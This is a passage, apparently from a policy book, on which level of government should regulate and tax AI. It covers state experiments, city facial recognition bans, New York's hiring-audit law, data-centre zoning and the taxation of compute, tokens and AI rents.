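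China has run AI experiments at two levels of government. Shenzhen and Shanghai adopted their own rules to promote the AI industry in 2022. Shenzhen's rules let companies try out low-risk products that meet advanced international standards when China has not yet set its own. The national science ministry began naming AI pilot zones in 2019, most of them cities, to test technologies and policies. Its guidelines favoured places that already had strong research and an established AI industry. Choosing such places makes sense for building an industry, but it repeats the selection of favourable sites that Wang and Yang found in earlier experiments. The easiest results to count are new companies, investment and patents, and a city like Shenzhen would probably have had plenty of these anyway. No one seems to have published a measurement of whether the local rules prevented any harm.

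### Experiments that do not stay local

Utah can learn from its prescription trial because the patients are in Utah. If the software makes mistakes, the state can end the agreement, and patients in Nevada will not have been harmed. The same is true of an AI tutor in Toledo's schools. Other districts can compare their pupils with Toledo's, provided someone tests both groups in the same way.

Researchers can't measure the effect of SB 53 by comparing California with other states, because a developer that writes a safety plan for California will normally use it for the model it sells everywhere. Texans therefore get any protection the law provides and bear a share of any costs. This may be good for Texans, but it means Texas can't serve as a control group. Researchers can compare developers before and after the law took effect, though AI changes so quickly that they would struggle to separate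 the law's effect from other changes in 2026. They could also compare developers just above and just below the revenue threshold for the law's stricter duties, but too few companies train models of this kind for the comparison to mean much.

States therefore learn less from laboratory federalism when a product is the same everywhere. More states can pass laws about the same few developers without producing much new knowledge. The Great American AI Act would have made the main duties in the state frontier laws national. This resembles Callander and Harstad's tournament, except that the bill's sponsors in Congress had no results by which to pick a winner.

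Catastrophic risks undermine Brandeis's claim more directly, because a state's experiment does put the rest of the country at risk. Suppose ten states host the training of advanced models under different safety rules, and each state's rules leave a 1 percent chance per year (an invented figure) of a disaster that would harm people everywhere. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one such disaster in a year is almost 10 percent. The states would learn which rules had failed only after people everywhere had been harmed. They would learn little from a run of years without a disaster, since most years would pass without one even under bad rules.

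The danger is greater with lax rules than with strict ones. If Ohio requires too much testing, models arrive late or developers leave, but Ohio can repeal the requirement. If it requires too little, the damage may be permanent. A federal floor would rule out the most dangerous experiments and still let states try stricter rules. Opponents can fairly reply that strict rules also do harm outside the state, because delaying a model that helps doctors or researchers affects patients everywhere. But a legislature can usually see that harm building up and change its mind.

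Governments can also learn about catastrophic risks from near misses, which happen more often than disasters. METR's account of the July attack, for example, came from investigating one company's systems rather than comparing the laws of different states, and any regulator can use it.

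## City powers over AI and their limits

New York City has one of the few American AI laws old enough to have a track record. Since July 2023, the city has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to pay for a yearly bias audit and publish a summary of the results. Cities also govern their own agencies, for instance by forbidding the police to use facial recognition, and they buy or run AI services, such as chatbots that answer residents' questions. Regulating private firms requires more legal authority than either of these, and many cities lack it.

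### Home rule, Dillon's rule and local self-government

The US Constitution doesn't mention cities. The Supreme Court held in 1907 that a state may enlarge, shrink or abolish its cities as it pleases, so an American city has only the powers its state gives it.

Under Dillon's rule, which the Iowa judge John Dillon set out in 1868, a city has only the powers that the state expressly grants, the powers that those grants necessarily imply, and the powers it cannot function without. If there is reasonable doubt about a power, the city doesn't have it. Home rule, by contrast, authorizes a city to legislate on local matters without specific permission from its state. Missouri put home rule in its constitution in 1875, and most states now have some version of it.

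Suppose a city under Dillon's rule and a home rule city both want to copy New York's hiring law. The Dillon's rule city must find a state statute that lets it regulate how private employers hire, and it probably won't find one. The home rule city can go ahead unless a court decides that hiring is a statewide matter or that the ordinance conflicts with state law. Home rule mostly lets a city act without waiting for the state's permission, and it usually gives little protection if the legislature later passes a law to stop the city. A state can generally order its cities not to regulate a subject, which Congress may not do to state legislatures.

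Many European constitutions protect cities better. Germany's Basic Law guarantees municipalities the right to manage local affairs on their own responsibility, within the limits of the law, and a municipality can go to the Federal Constitutional Court if a statute violates that right. The European Charter of Local Self-Government, a 1985 Council of Europe treaty, commits its parties to a similar principle. But "local affairs" is a narrow category. Munich can decide whether city hall uses the Toronto firm's hiring tool, but it cannot pass a hiring law for private employers, because employment law is federal and European. Cities and regions also had a limited role in making the AI Act, which Klaus and Polsky (2023) describe in *Subnational Practices in AI Policy* as largely consultative.

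### Facial recognition bans

In May 2019 San Francisco became the first American city to ban its police and other departments from using facial recognition (Mehrotra, 2019, *San Francisco Bans Facial-Recognition Tools for Its Police and Other City Departments*). The ban covered 53 departments. According to Biometric Update's *San Francisco passes ban on police and city use*, the ban exempted the airport and the port, and it still allowed businesses to use the technology and the police to use footage from private cameras.

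Roughly 18 cities had banned police use of facial recognition by the end of 2020, and five more did so in 2021, but none followed in 2022 or 2023, according to Biometric Update's *US cities weigh value of facial recognition for police*. Nearly all of these bans are instructions from a city to its own staff, which makes them legally straightforward. Portland, Oregon, went further in 2020 and also banned the technology in restaurants, shops and other private places open to the public. Companies that violate this ban may have to pay $1,000 a day, as the law firm Akin Gump notes in *Portland City Council Passes Strongest Ban on Facial Recognition in US*.

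When a city bans its staff from using facial recognition, other agencies and businesses can still run searches. The Markup's *Police Say They Can Use Facial Recognition, Despite Bans* (2021) examined 17 bans and found that in six of the cities, officials acknowledged gaps that let the police get results from these outside sources. Pittsburgh's ordinance exempts technology that another government body operates. In Northampton, Massachusetts, the police chief thought his officers could use outside results, but a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union read the city's ordinance as forbidding them to spend any working time on facial recognition.

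In 2020, San Francisco police circulated a photo of someone suspected of firing a gun. A regional intelligence centre, which federal, state and local agencies run together, put the photo through its facial recognition software and sent back a name. The centre isn't a city department, so the city's facial recognition ban doesn't bind it. City officials objected that the ban still barred the police from using the match. The police replied that several officers had recognised the suspect on their own, but said that in future they could not use an identification that came from facial recognition.

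A later Washington Post investigation, summarised in FindBiometrics' *Police Circumvent FRT Bans by Asking Neighbors for Help*, found that San Francisco's police had asked other forces for facial recognition searches five times since 2019, without a match, and that police in Austin, Texas, had asked at least 13 times since 2020. These are small numbers for large cities, so if they are complete, the bans greatly reduced the use of facial recognition without ending it. But they may be incomplete, because police reports often omit the technology. The Markup describes arrests in Miami and Jacksonville in which police used facial recognition but didn't mention it in the arrest reports.

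Some people see the gaps as a merit. After the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, the governor of Massachusetts argued that police needed facial recognition for such cases. Rising crime then weakened support for the bans. Virginia prohibited local police from using facial recognition in 2021 and dropped the prohibition a year later (Reuters' *U.S. cities are backing off banning facial recognition as crime rises*, 2022). New Orleans, which led the country in murders halfway through 2022, let police use it again that summer under new conditions (Campus Safety's *Rising Murder Rate Prompts Reversal, Revision of Facial Recognition Bans*, 2022).

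San Francisco has kept its ban, but in March 2024 its voters passed Proposition E, which removed safeguards on camera networks and drones. *What happened to SF's privacy culture?*, a critical article in the local news outlet 48 Hills, reports that the advocacy group Secure Justice is now suing the city for breaking the ban. Most of the other bans also seem to be in force in 2026, though police in those cities may still get help from neighbouring forces.

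### Licence-plate readers and the power to cancel a contract

Many of the local fights in 2026 were about cameras that read licence plates. In November, San Diego's council voted unanimously to stop using Flock's camera system, five months after a majority had voted to keep it (PANA's *San Diego City Council votes unanimously to end use of Flock*, 2026). Fresno also dropped Flock but bought plate readers from another company, Axon, over residents' objections (Morano's *Axon cameras in Fresno replace Flock, despite outcry from residents*, 2026). Urbana, Illinois, now requires its council to approve new surveillance technology before the police can use it (WAND-TV's *Urbana City Council passes sweeping surveillance tech regulations*).

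Cancelling a camera contract can work better than restricting what others do with the data. California law bars its police from sharing plate records with agencies outside the state. Yet 48 Hills cites a report that out-of-state agencies made more than 1.6 million searches of San Francisco's records, at least 19 of them related to federal immigration enforcement. A city with no cameras has no new records for anyone to search. It also loses whatever help the cameras gave in finding stolen cars and suspects, but the residents who bear that loss also elect the council, so the decision and its effects are matched about as well as they can be at the city level.

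### New York City's law on hiring tools

Local Law 144 applies to software that "substantially assists or replaces" human judgment in hiring or promotion. The city's rules narrow this to three situations: the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion based on other factors. If a New York employer buys the Toronto firm's program, the law applies when the program's score counts for 60 percent of the decision and an interview for 40, but not when the two count equally.

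Employers covered by the law must hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor groups applicants by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, and calculates the share of each group that the tool selected. The auditor then divides each group's share by the share for the most-selected group to get its impact ratio. American regulators have long used the rule of thumb that a ratio below four-fifths, or 0.8, is a reason to look for discrimination.

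Employers may pool their data with that of other customers of the same vendor. The table uses invented figures to show the possible effects of pooling.

| Data | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| This employer | 100 of 250 (40%) | 60 of 200 (30%) | 0.75 |
| Other customers | 400 of 1,000 (40%) | 380 of 1,000 (38%) | 0.95 |
| Pooled | 500 of 1,250 (40%) | 440 of 1,200 (36.7%) | 0.92 |

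The employer could publish 0.92, although its own ratio is below the rule of thumb. It could also lawfully publish 0.75 and carry on, because Local Law 144 requires a number but sets no minimum. (Federal and state discrimination law still applies.)

The employer must also tell candidates that it uses such a tool and what the tool assesses. Candidates may ask for a different process, but the employer must provide one only if another law, such as disability law, requires it. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, so a single violation could cost up to $547,500 over a year.

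*Null Compliance* (2024) tested how much a job seeker could find out five months after the law took effect. For the study, 155 trained Cornell students searched the websites of 391 employers for up to half an hour each. The students and a follow-up survey found 18 audit reports and 13 notices, and only 11 employers had published both. The sample leans towards professional jobs because it consisted largely of employers that hire Cornell graduates.

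An employer without a visible report didn't necessarily break the law. It might use no such tool, might have decided its tool falls outside the definition, or might have put the report where nobody could find it. The researchers call this "null compliance", meaning that outsiders can count the employers who comply but not those who don't. Of 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

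The published results look suspiciously good. Only 9 of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, yet auditors told researchers in a companion study that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, score below that threshold. Some auditors also had clients who paid for an audit and then kept it private. This can be sensible, since publishing a bad ratio would help anyone who wanted to sue the company for discrimination. By November 2024, Gerchick and colleagues (2025) could find audits for only about 2 percent of the Fortune 500.

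The state comptroller, New York's chief auditor, then examined how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. His staff posed as complainants and called the city's helpline. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75 percent of the test calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to take the complaint to the employer. The department had reviewed 32 companies that published audits and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations.

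The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. It fully accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations. The ones it declined included finding out why so few people complain and setting up a process to look for violations that nobody has complained about.

### Was the city the wrong level?

Most of Local Law 144's problems came from choices that a state or national legislature could also have made, presumably with much the same result. The city's first proposed rules would have covered most automated hiring tools, but the final version narrowed the definition (NYSSCPA's *New York City's Law for Disclosure of AI in Hiring Falls Short*, 2024). The city also created no public register of audits and let employers decide whether the law applied to them.

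Vendors are a harder problem, because an auditor often needs to know how the developer trained the tool, and the employer usually doesn't know. *Null Compliance* argues that a city has power over employers within its borders but not over developers based elsewhere. A city indeed can't inspect a firm's offices in Toronto, but the argument underrates what a large city can demand of vendors that want to sell there. The bill that the New York City Council first considered in 2020 would have put the duty on vendors by banning the sale of unaudited hiring tools in the city. A court might have struck it down, and a small city that tried it might have lost its suppliers, but New York, with more than eight million people, had a decent chance of making it work.

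Enforcement also depends partly on a city's size. If the largest city in the country can't find the staff to check 32 audits properly, a smaller city such as Toledo won't either. But the comptroller's findings suggest that effort mattered at least as much, since the department rarely used its own investigation procedures or the city's technology experts. *Null Compliance* attributes the weak enforcement to the law, which it says gives the department no power to investigate without a complaint. The comptroller's staff concluded that the department has this power but seldom used it. They are probably right, because the department's commissioner can issue subpoenas, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026).

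Recent changes in the city come close to testing this question. Mayor Zohran Mamdani has given the department more money and staff, and its new commissioner, Sam Levine, used to run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. If the department now finds many violations under the unchanged law, then weak enforcement was a large part of the problem, but if employers keep answering that the law doesn't apply to them, the problem is the definition.

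States have adopted or proposed other designs. Illinois has required employers to give notice when they use AI in employment decisions since January 2026, and it also bans discriminatory uses (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026). Bills in New York State would close the gap in the city's definition and let applicants sue developers and vendors as well as employers (Fisher Phillips, *New York Lawmakers Aim to Close Loopholes*). But a right to sue would help only applicants who suspect that something went wrong, and rejected applicants rarely see how the tool ranked anyone else.

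In October 2026, New York City proposed a rule on customer-service chatbots that would make companies tell customers when they are dealing with an automated system and offer a human instead, as Sundaram (2026) reports in *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots*. Complaints may work better for this rule because customers know at once when they can't reach a human.

The hiring law led some employers to stop using automated tools in the city, even though nobody was enforcing it (Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back*, 2024). It is unknown whether this helped applicants, because the law does not require bias audits of the people who read applications instead.

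### Registers and city services

In September 2020 Amsterdam and Helsinki opened public registers of the algorithms they use. An entry explains in plain language what a system does, what data it uses, who supervises it and whom to contact about it. Amsterdam's early entries included a system that helped officials look for illegal holiday rentals. A register like this costs little and needs no authority over private firms. But residents can read only about the systems officials have listed, and the most sensitive ones may be missing.

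New York City has the same problem on a larger scale. Its agencies report their tools every year, and the 2026 list was the longest yet. But the state comptroller found that the city had no complete inventory, partly because it relies on agencies to report on themselves (City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance*, 2026). A new Office of Algorithmic Accountability was due by June 2026 to assess the tools and take complaints. By August the city had budgeted for six positions but announced nothing more.

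The city's chatbot for business owners shows what can happen without such checks. New York launched it in October 2023 to answer questions about permits and regulations. In March 2024 journalists found that some of its advice would have led people to break the law. For example, it said that employers could take a cut of their workers' tips and that shops could refuse cash. The city added warnings but left it online. Mamdani said in January 2026 that he would shut it down.

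Amsterdam handled a riskier system with more care. It built a model to flag welfare applications for investigation, adjusted it to reduce bias against people without Dutch nationality, and tested it in a 2023 trial. The model showed different biases in the trial, and the city dropped it. New York's chatbot would have been easier to test, because the city's lawyers could have checked its answers to questions such as whether a shop may refuse cash.

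Dedyaev (2026), in *Algorithmic Governance in the United States*, compared 30 public uses of AI, ten each from city, state and federal government. He sorted them into systems that mainly control people, by detecting violations or restricting access to benefits, and systems that mainly support services. Eight city cases were for support, compared with six state cases and four federal ones. This is weak evidence that cities mostly use AI for everyday services, because Dedyaev chose the cases to illustrate patterns rather than to represent all public uses, and a sample with more city police departments would give different results. The state group also includes two statutes and a downtown authority's facial recognition cameras, and he counts the postal service's mail sorting as control.

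He also found that none of the cities he examined developed its complex AI systems entirely by itself, and this finding is probably more reliable. A city that depends on vendors can still set conditions before it buys, and Klaus and Polsky suggest that cities do this jointly to get more leverage. In 2023, San José started a coalition of public agencies that shares model contract terms and a standard fact sheet for vendors to fill in. Cities can use these to get information from a developer they have no legal power over, as long as the developer wants their business.

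Cities can also decline to use AI. In September 2026, New York City announced a moratorium on generative AI in its schools. *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (NYC Mayor's Office, 2026) called it the broadest in the country.

### Where data centres may go

Zoning gives local governments some control over AI's physical infrastructure, even in Virginia, a Dillon's rule state, because a state statute grants counties the power to zone. In March 2025 Loudoun County, which has the world's largest concentration of data centres, ended automatic approval of new ones on land zoned for them, so each now needs a vote. St. Charles, Missouri, imposed a one-year moratorium on new data centres that August, and localities in Georgia, Indiana and Michigan also adopted pauses.

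The Regulatory Review defends this authority on the ground that data centres affect local water, electricity, property values and jobs, which states and localities have long experience managing. But most of that experience belongs to state utility commissions and environmental agencies. A town council knows about traffic and noise, but a large data centre can raise electricity costs for people across a region who cannot vote in the town.

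A town that collects the property tax may approve a project that harms its neighbours, or refuse one that would benefit many people elsewhere. Suppose a data centre does 10 worth of damage to a town, pays it 6 in tax, and is worth 20 to everyone else after tax. The town loses 4 and votes no, although the total gain would be 16. If the state overrides the vote, it secures that gain but leaves the town worse off. If the state instead pays the town 5 on top of the tax, the town gains 1 and has a reason to approve the project.

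A project that a city refuses often goes ahead elsewhere. In August 2025, Tucson's council unanimously rejected a plan to annex land for a large data centre, which would have given the site city water. The developer continued outside the city limits with a design that needed much less water. The council protected the city's water supply, a large part of the dispute, but had little influence over whether anyone built the data centre. Zoning is even less useful for controlling which models a company trains, because a council can hardly tell from a building plan whether the chips will train a new model or run an existing one.

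### When higher governments override cities

West Virginia passed a law in 2025 that exempts certain large data centres from local zoning, noise and lighting rules. It also leaves the host county only part of the property tax, so the county loses both its veto and much of its compensation. The Netherlands, by contrast, overrode its municipalities to restrict data centres. The council of Zeewolde, a town of about 23,000 people, approved a huge data centre for Meta in December 2021. Two months later the national government announced a pause on new data centres of that size, and it later restricted them to a few places. Meta gave up the project. Both governments could argue that the effects reached beyond the town. The Dutch government had the stronger case, because the Meta project would have used a great deal of the country's scarce renewable electricity, whereas the noise and lighting that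 West Virginia took over mainly affect people nearby.

States have also begun to override cities on AI itself. California's SB 53 stops cities from adopting their own rules on how developers of the most advanced models manage catastrophic risks. This restriction is easy to defend, because a city would bear an even smaller share of a global disaster than a state would, and the state's rules address the same risks.

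Texas went much further with its AI law, in force since January 2026, which displaces any local ordinance or rule on the use of AI systems. That would rule out a Texan version of Local Law 144, and businesses can reasonably argue that a separate hiring law in each Dallas suburb would be burdensome. But read literally, the clause might also stop Austin from restricting its own police's use of AI. The case for uniform rules concerns companies that operate in many places, and there is no obvious reason for it to extend to which software a city's employees may use.

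## Which level should tax AI rents, compute and automated production

West Virginia took zoning power and tax revenue from its data-centre counties, but a reason for moving one to the state may not apply to the other. Tax assignment is the question of which level of government should levy which tax, and the usual starting point is a set of rules that the American economist Richard Musgrave published in 1983.

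### Musgrave's rules

Musgrave thought local governments should tax things that cannot easily move, such as land and buildings. If a town taxes something mobile, the owner may take it elsewhere, and the town then loses both the business and the revenue.

He gave redistributive taxes mainly to the central government. A city that taxes its rich residents heavily to support its poor ones gives the rich a reason to leave, and gives poor people elsewhere a reason to come. Taxing high incomes at higher rates also requires one authority to add up what a person earns everywhere. (Wartime moved a good deal of income tax to the centre too, for other reasons.)

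The centre should also tax resources that only a few regions have, such as oil. Otherwise a region with oil can offer low taxes and generous services, and people and firms move there for a share of the oil money, even if they would be more productive elsewhere. User charges suit any level, but localities rely on them most, because a town can identify and bill the people who use its water mains.

*The revenue assignment problem* similarly concludes that corporate income tax and value-added tax work best at the federal level, because state versions distort where companies locate and are complicated to comply with. It adds that states can put a surcharge on the federal personal income tax, which lets them set their own rate without building a second tax system.

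AI falls under several of these rules at once. A data-centre building is immobile, the servers inside it are less so, and a company can copy a trained model to another country in hours. AI profits, like oil profits, arise in a few places.

### Two regions competing for data centres

Suppose regions A and B each host 100 units of data-centre capacity and tax it at 10 a unit. A raises its rate to 12, and 20 units move to B.

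| Tax rates | A's revenue | B's revenue | Joint revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both at 10 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| A at 12, B at 10 | 960 | 1,200 | 2,160 |
| A at 8, B at 10 | 960 | 800 | 1,760 |
| Both at 12 | 1,200 | 1,200 | 2,400 |

If A raises its rate, it loses 40 and B gains 200 without doing anything. A has no reason to count B's gain, so it keeps its rate at 10, although raising it would increase the two regions' combined revenue by 160. This is a spillover like those in the earlier sections, but of revenue.

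The third row assumes that capacity responds as strongly to a tax cut as to a rise. Neither region then gains by changing its rate from 10 on its own, so both stay there even though a common rate of 12 would bring each of them 1,200. The rate they settle at depends on how readily capacity moves. If it moved twice as readily, they would end up at 5. If only 10 units left when A raised its rate to 12, A would collect 1,080 and would therefore choose the higher rate.

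A national government could set 12 for both regions. But if data centres can also leave the country, the nation is in A's position and some other country is in B's.

Higher joint revenue isn't always better for the public. Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan argued in 1980 that tax competition usefully restrains governments that would otherwise tax and spend too much. Whether this restraint helps the public depends on what governments do with the money, which the example leaves out.

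### What states gave up for data centres

In the United States, 38 states offer data centres tax incentives, most often an exemption from sales tax on servers and other equipment. These incentives have cost far more than states expected. Bloomberg Tax's *Data Centers Won Billions in Tax Breaks. Some States Are Balking* reports that Virginia's exemption cost $1.6 billion in fiscal year 2025, about 16 times the early annual projections. Texas had expected to give up $130 million but gave up more than $1 billion. Ohio also gave up $1.6 billion, against a projected $136 million, according to TechRadar's *A torrent of states are repealing data center tax exemptions*.

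Whether a state lost this money depends on whether the data centres would have come anyway. Virginia's legislative auditors estimated in 2019 that about 90 percent of the investment would not have come to Virginia without the exemption. If so, Virginia did much better from the exemption than the headline cost suggests. But much of that investment would presumably have gone to other states, so the country gained far less than Virginia did.

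The National Taxpayers Union's *Sound Policies Not Subsidies* (2026) denies that the exemptions are subsidies. States almost always exempt business equipment from sales tax, with good reason, since a tax on equipment gets built into the price of the product, and customers then pay sales tax on that price as well. This reasoning is sound, but many states don't tax AI services when a customer buys them, so neither the server nor the service is taxed. Some of these exemptions also look like bids for investment. Virginia's requires a company to invest at least $150 million, a condition that would make little sense in an ordinary rule about equipment.

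The level of government that grants a tax exemption doesn't always bear the cost. AutoInformed's *Data Center Tax Abatements Threaten State Budgets and You* cites a projection by Good Jobs First, a group critical of such incentives, that Georgia's state exemptions will cost its local governments $1.1 billion in 2026. Voters may also be unable to find out how much is lost. States Newsroom's *Many states don't report losses from data center tax breaks, study says* (2026) reports that fourteen states do not disclose their losses.

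States have recently begun to reconsider their tax incentives for data centres, and by June 2026 about two dozen of the 38 were considering cuts (Bloomberg Tax's *State Tax Incentives for Data Centers in Flux as Concerns Merge* (2026)). Ohio's governor imposed a moratorium on new exemptions, and Illinois and Arizona paused theirs. Virginia's legislature ended its regular session without a budget because it could not agree on the exemption. It later put a new tax on the electricity that data centres use, according to the National Taxpayers Union's *More Data Center Chicanery*.

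That fits the two-region example but counts against the claim that tax competition always drives rates to zero. Sites with enough electricity are scarce, so a data centre can't move as readily as it could a few years ago. A state also loses less by ending its exemption when its rivals are ending theirs.

Bernie Moreno, a Republican senator from Ohio, wants the federal government to stop states from competing for data centres with tax breaks. His bill would impose a federal tax equal to 100 percent of any incentive that a state or local government gives a large AI data centre (Staver, 2026, in *Ohio Senator Wants to Wipe Out Data Center Tax Breaks Nationwide*). Tax Foundation's *Should We Tax Artificial Intelligence?* notes that these incentives include state sales tax exemptions for servers and chips. States would keep the power to tax data centres and lose only the ability to undercut each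 other with special incentives. They could presumably still compete through tax rates that apply to everyone. Oregon, for example, has no sales tax, so it would have no sales tax exemption for the bill to cancel.

### Rents and normal returns

The normal return is the part of a company's profit that investors need to make the investment worthwhile, and anything above it is rent. *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) bases its advice on this distinction. Taxing the normal return discourages investment, but taxing rent doesn't, because the company would have invested for less.

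Rents are hard to distinguish from the normal return on a risky investment. Suppose ten developers each spend 10 on a model. Nine fail, and the tenth earns 115. Together they have made 15 on an outlay of 100, which may be little more than investors require for taking that risk. But the winner appears to have made a profit of 105. If a government takes half of that, the ten developers have 62.5 left between them, less than the 100 they spent, and nobody would have invested if they had expected the tax.

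A cash-flow tax avoids this by treating gains and losses alike. At a rate of 50 percent, the government refunds half of each developer's spending, 50 in all, and takes half of the winner's 115. The developers together put in 50 and receive 57.5, a return of 15 percent, the same as without the tax, and the government gains 7.5.

Such a tax needs a government with a large budget. The Senate Finance Committee Democratic Staff's *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers* (2026) puts this year's data-centre spending by the largest cloud companies at roughly $700 billion. Refunding half of that would cost $350 billion before any revenue came in, several times Ohio's annual spending.

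### Five things to tax

A tax authority can find excess profits only by seeing a company's worldwide accounts, which suggests taxing them at the national level or above. Companies can also shift profits to a low-tax country by having a subsidiary there own the model and charge the rest of the group for using it. It is debatable where the rent arises, since chip designers, model developers and the owners of unusual datasets may each earn some of it.

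A tax on the excess profits of the best-known AI companies would raise nothing for now. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI pay no federal corporate income tax because they make no profit, as Ramzanali (2026) notes in *34 Ways to Tax AI*. The profits go to companies such as Nvidia and Microsoft, which sell chips and computing services.

States can tax a share of profits without knowing where the rent arose. Most American states with a corporate income tax do this by taxing a part of a company's profit based on its sales in the state. This works fairly well because companies can move subsidiaries much more easily than customers.

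**Compute.** Korinek and Lockwood argue that taxing computing hardware would discourage useful investment in today's economy, because hardware is capital that companies can make more of. Ostertag (2026), in *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake*, adds that the tax would drive investment abroad.

The Senate staff's proposal resembles a compute tax. It would charge data-centre operators a low single-digit percentage of their receipts, but a company that uses its own data centre for its own AI service makes no sale to tax. The proposal would therefore tax the largest operators on either their actual receipts or an estimate based on their costs plus a profit margin, whichever is higher. Administering this takes a national tax authority with many accountants.

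A tax on receipts also does the opposite of taxing rent, because it takes a larger share of profit from less profitable firms. The Cato Institute (2026) argues that it is more destructive than taxing profit. Suppose two data centres each have receipts of 100, but one has costs of 95 and the other 70. A 3 percent tax takes 3 from each, which is 60 percent of the first one's profit and 10 percent of the second's. The staff paper's defenders could answer that demand is too strong for a small tax to matter much, and that profits are easier to hide than receipts. Both points are plausible, but they justify the tax as a convenient source of money rather than as a way to tax rents.

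**Tokens.** A token is a piece of text, such as a word or part of one, that a language model reads or produces. Developers already count tokens to bill their customers, so a national authority could audit the count. The authority could not easily count the tokens used by a firm in Munich that downloads an open model and runs it on its own computers.

The token is a poor unit to tax. A fixed levy of 50 cents per million tokens adds 5 percent to a price of $10 per million and 50 percent to a price of $1, so the tax grows heavier as AI gets cheaper. Developers could also redesign their models to use fewer, longer tokens. Taxing a percentage of the price avoids both problems and is close to an ordinary sales tax. In the summer of 2026, Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, proposed a token tax to pay for housing construction, infrastructure and care work as automation spreads (Osmonbekov,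 2026, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*). A co-sponsor said it would tax certain uses of AI, especially those that lead to job cuts, according to Thomson Reuters' *Experts Unpack Proliferating AI Tax Proposals*.

Korinek and Lockwood would exempt business use and tax only tokens that people buy for themselves. That design raises money more efficiently, but it would miss most of what worries Casar, because businesses buy the AI that replaces accountants.

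**Robots and automated output.** Even the employer may not know what to report for a robot tax. Douglas Holtz-Eakin, a former head of the Congressional Budget Office, asked "What counts as one robot?" in Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI* (2026). A factory can also move, so a state that was the only one to tax robots would be in the same position as region A. Korinek and Lockwood see one good reason for such a tax, which is that it might steer companies towards inventions that make workers more productive instead of replacing them. That effect depends on the size of the market the tax covers, because an inventor might redesign a machine for the whole United States but probably not for Ohio alone.

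**Consumption.** If AI reduces what people earn from work, Korinek and Lockwood expect consumption taxes to become the main source of revenue. People buy things where they live, so this tax base moves least between jurisdictions. Governments can now largely collect these taxes even when the seller is abroad. When someone in Munich subscribes to an American chatbot, the company charges German value-added tax. It can register in one EU country, which passes on the tax owed to the others. Since a 2018 Supreme Court ruling, American states have been able to make out-of-state sellers collect their sales taxes.

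| Base | Who can observe it | Can it move? | Where rent arises | Who probably bears the tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excess profits | National authorities with worldwide accounts | Yes, on paper | Chips, models, scarce data | Shareholders, wherever they live |
| Compute | Operators; national authorities through audits | Yes, before construction | Mostly with chip designers | Operators at first, then AI customers |
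| Tokens | Developers that sell them | Yes, especially with open models | With the developer, if it has few rivals | Mostly customers |
| Data-centre property and electricity | Local assessors and utilities | Hardly, once built | Scarce sites with power | Landowners and operators |
| Robots and automated output | Employers, if anyone can define them | Yes, over some years | With the inventor or patent holder | Customers, workers and owners |
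| Consumption | Sellers and banks | Very little | Nowhere in particular | Mostly customers |

A local tax is clearly sensible only for property and electricity. Assessors can inspect the building, and the utility meters the electricity, though a data centre with its own gas turbines can avoid the meter. Local governments may still administer these taxes badly. AJC's *Data Surge* (2026) reports that critics have accused Fulton County, Georgia, of undervaluing data centres.

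A county should also be careful about how much it takes. A sudden tax rise on an existing data centre looks like a tax on rent because the centre cannot leave, but it also takes part of the return the owner expected when building it, which may deter the next company from investing. Charging for the actual costs of roads, water and power lines carries much less of this risk. In Washington State, Governor Bob Ferguson has proposed making developers bear the costs of the power they use and ending the last tax exemption for new data centres (Robinson, 2026, in *Data Centers To Lose Out on Tax Breaks*).

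### Digital services taxes and the OECD deal

Countries have already disputed who may tax the profits of technology companies with few local offices and many local users. France has charged large digital companies 3 percent of some of their French revenue since 2019, and Britain has charged 2 percent since 2020. These digital services taxes cover services such as online marketplaces and targeted advertising, so they mostly don't apply to AI subscriptions.

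Digital services taxes were meant to fall on foreign companies, but much of the burden seems to have fallen within the countries that imposed them. Amazon raised its fees for French sellers by about 3 percent, and Google added a 2 percent charge for advertisements shown in Britain. The United States regards the taxes as discrimination against American companies. In June 2025 President Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over its tax, and Canada dropped it within days, just before the first payments were due.

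More than 130 countries had tried to settle the matter in 2021 through the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. Their deal had two pillars. The first would let the countries where the largest companies have customers tax a quarter of those companies' profits above 10 percent of revenue. If a company made a profit of $30 billion on revenue of $100 billion, $20 billion would be above the 10 percent threshold, and its customers' countries would divide $5 billion of taxable profit among them. The second pillar sets a minimum tax of 15 percent on the profits of large multinationals in each country.

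The first pillar is the closest governments have come to a formula for sharing rents between countries, but it depends on a treaty that has never come into force. The second pillar is law in the European Union and many other countries, but in January 2026 the countries behind the deal agreed to exempt American-owned groups from its main cross-border rules. Countries may still apply their own minimum tax to what those groups earn locally. Most of the big AI companies are American, so a country where such a company reports little profit has lost much of what the second pillar offered it.

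The European Union has struggled to agree on common taxes because tax laws need the consent of every member state, whereas it could adopt the AI Act by majority vote. In 2018 the Commission proposed a digital services tax for the whole Union, and a few governments, including Ireland's, blocked it. Hungary held up the minimum corporate tax for six months in 2022. Ireland hosts the European headquarters of several American technology companies, so it has a stake in where their profits are taxed, and it can veto changes. Small states argue that low taxes are one of the few ways they can compete with large markets, and that taxation is too central to self-government for others to decide. This argument has some force for taxes on a country's own residents, but less for taxes on profits that a company earned from customers in the other 26 countries.

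### How Norway, Alaska and Canada share oil money

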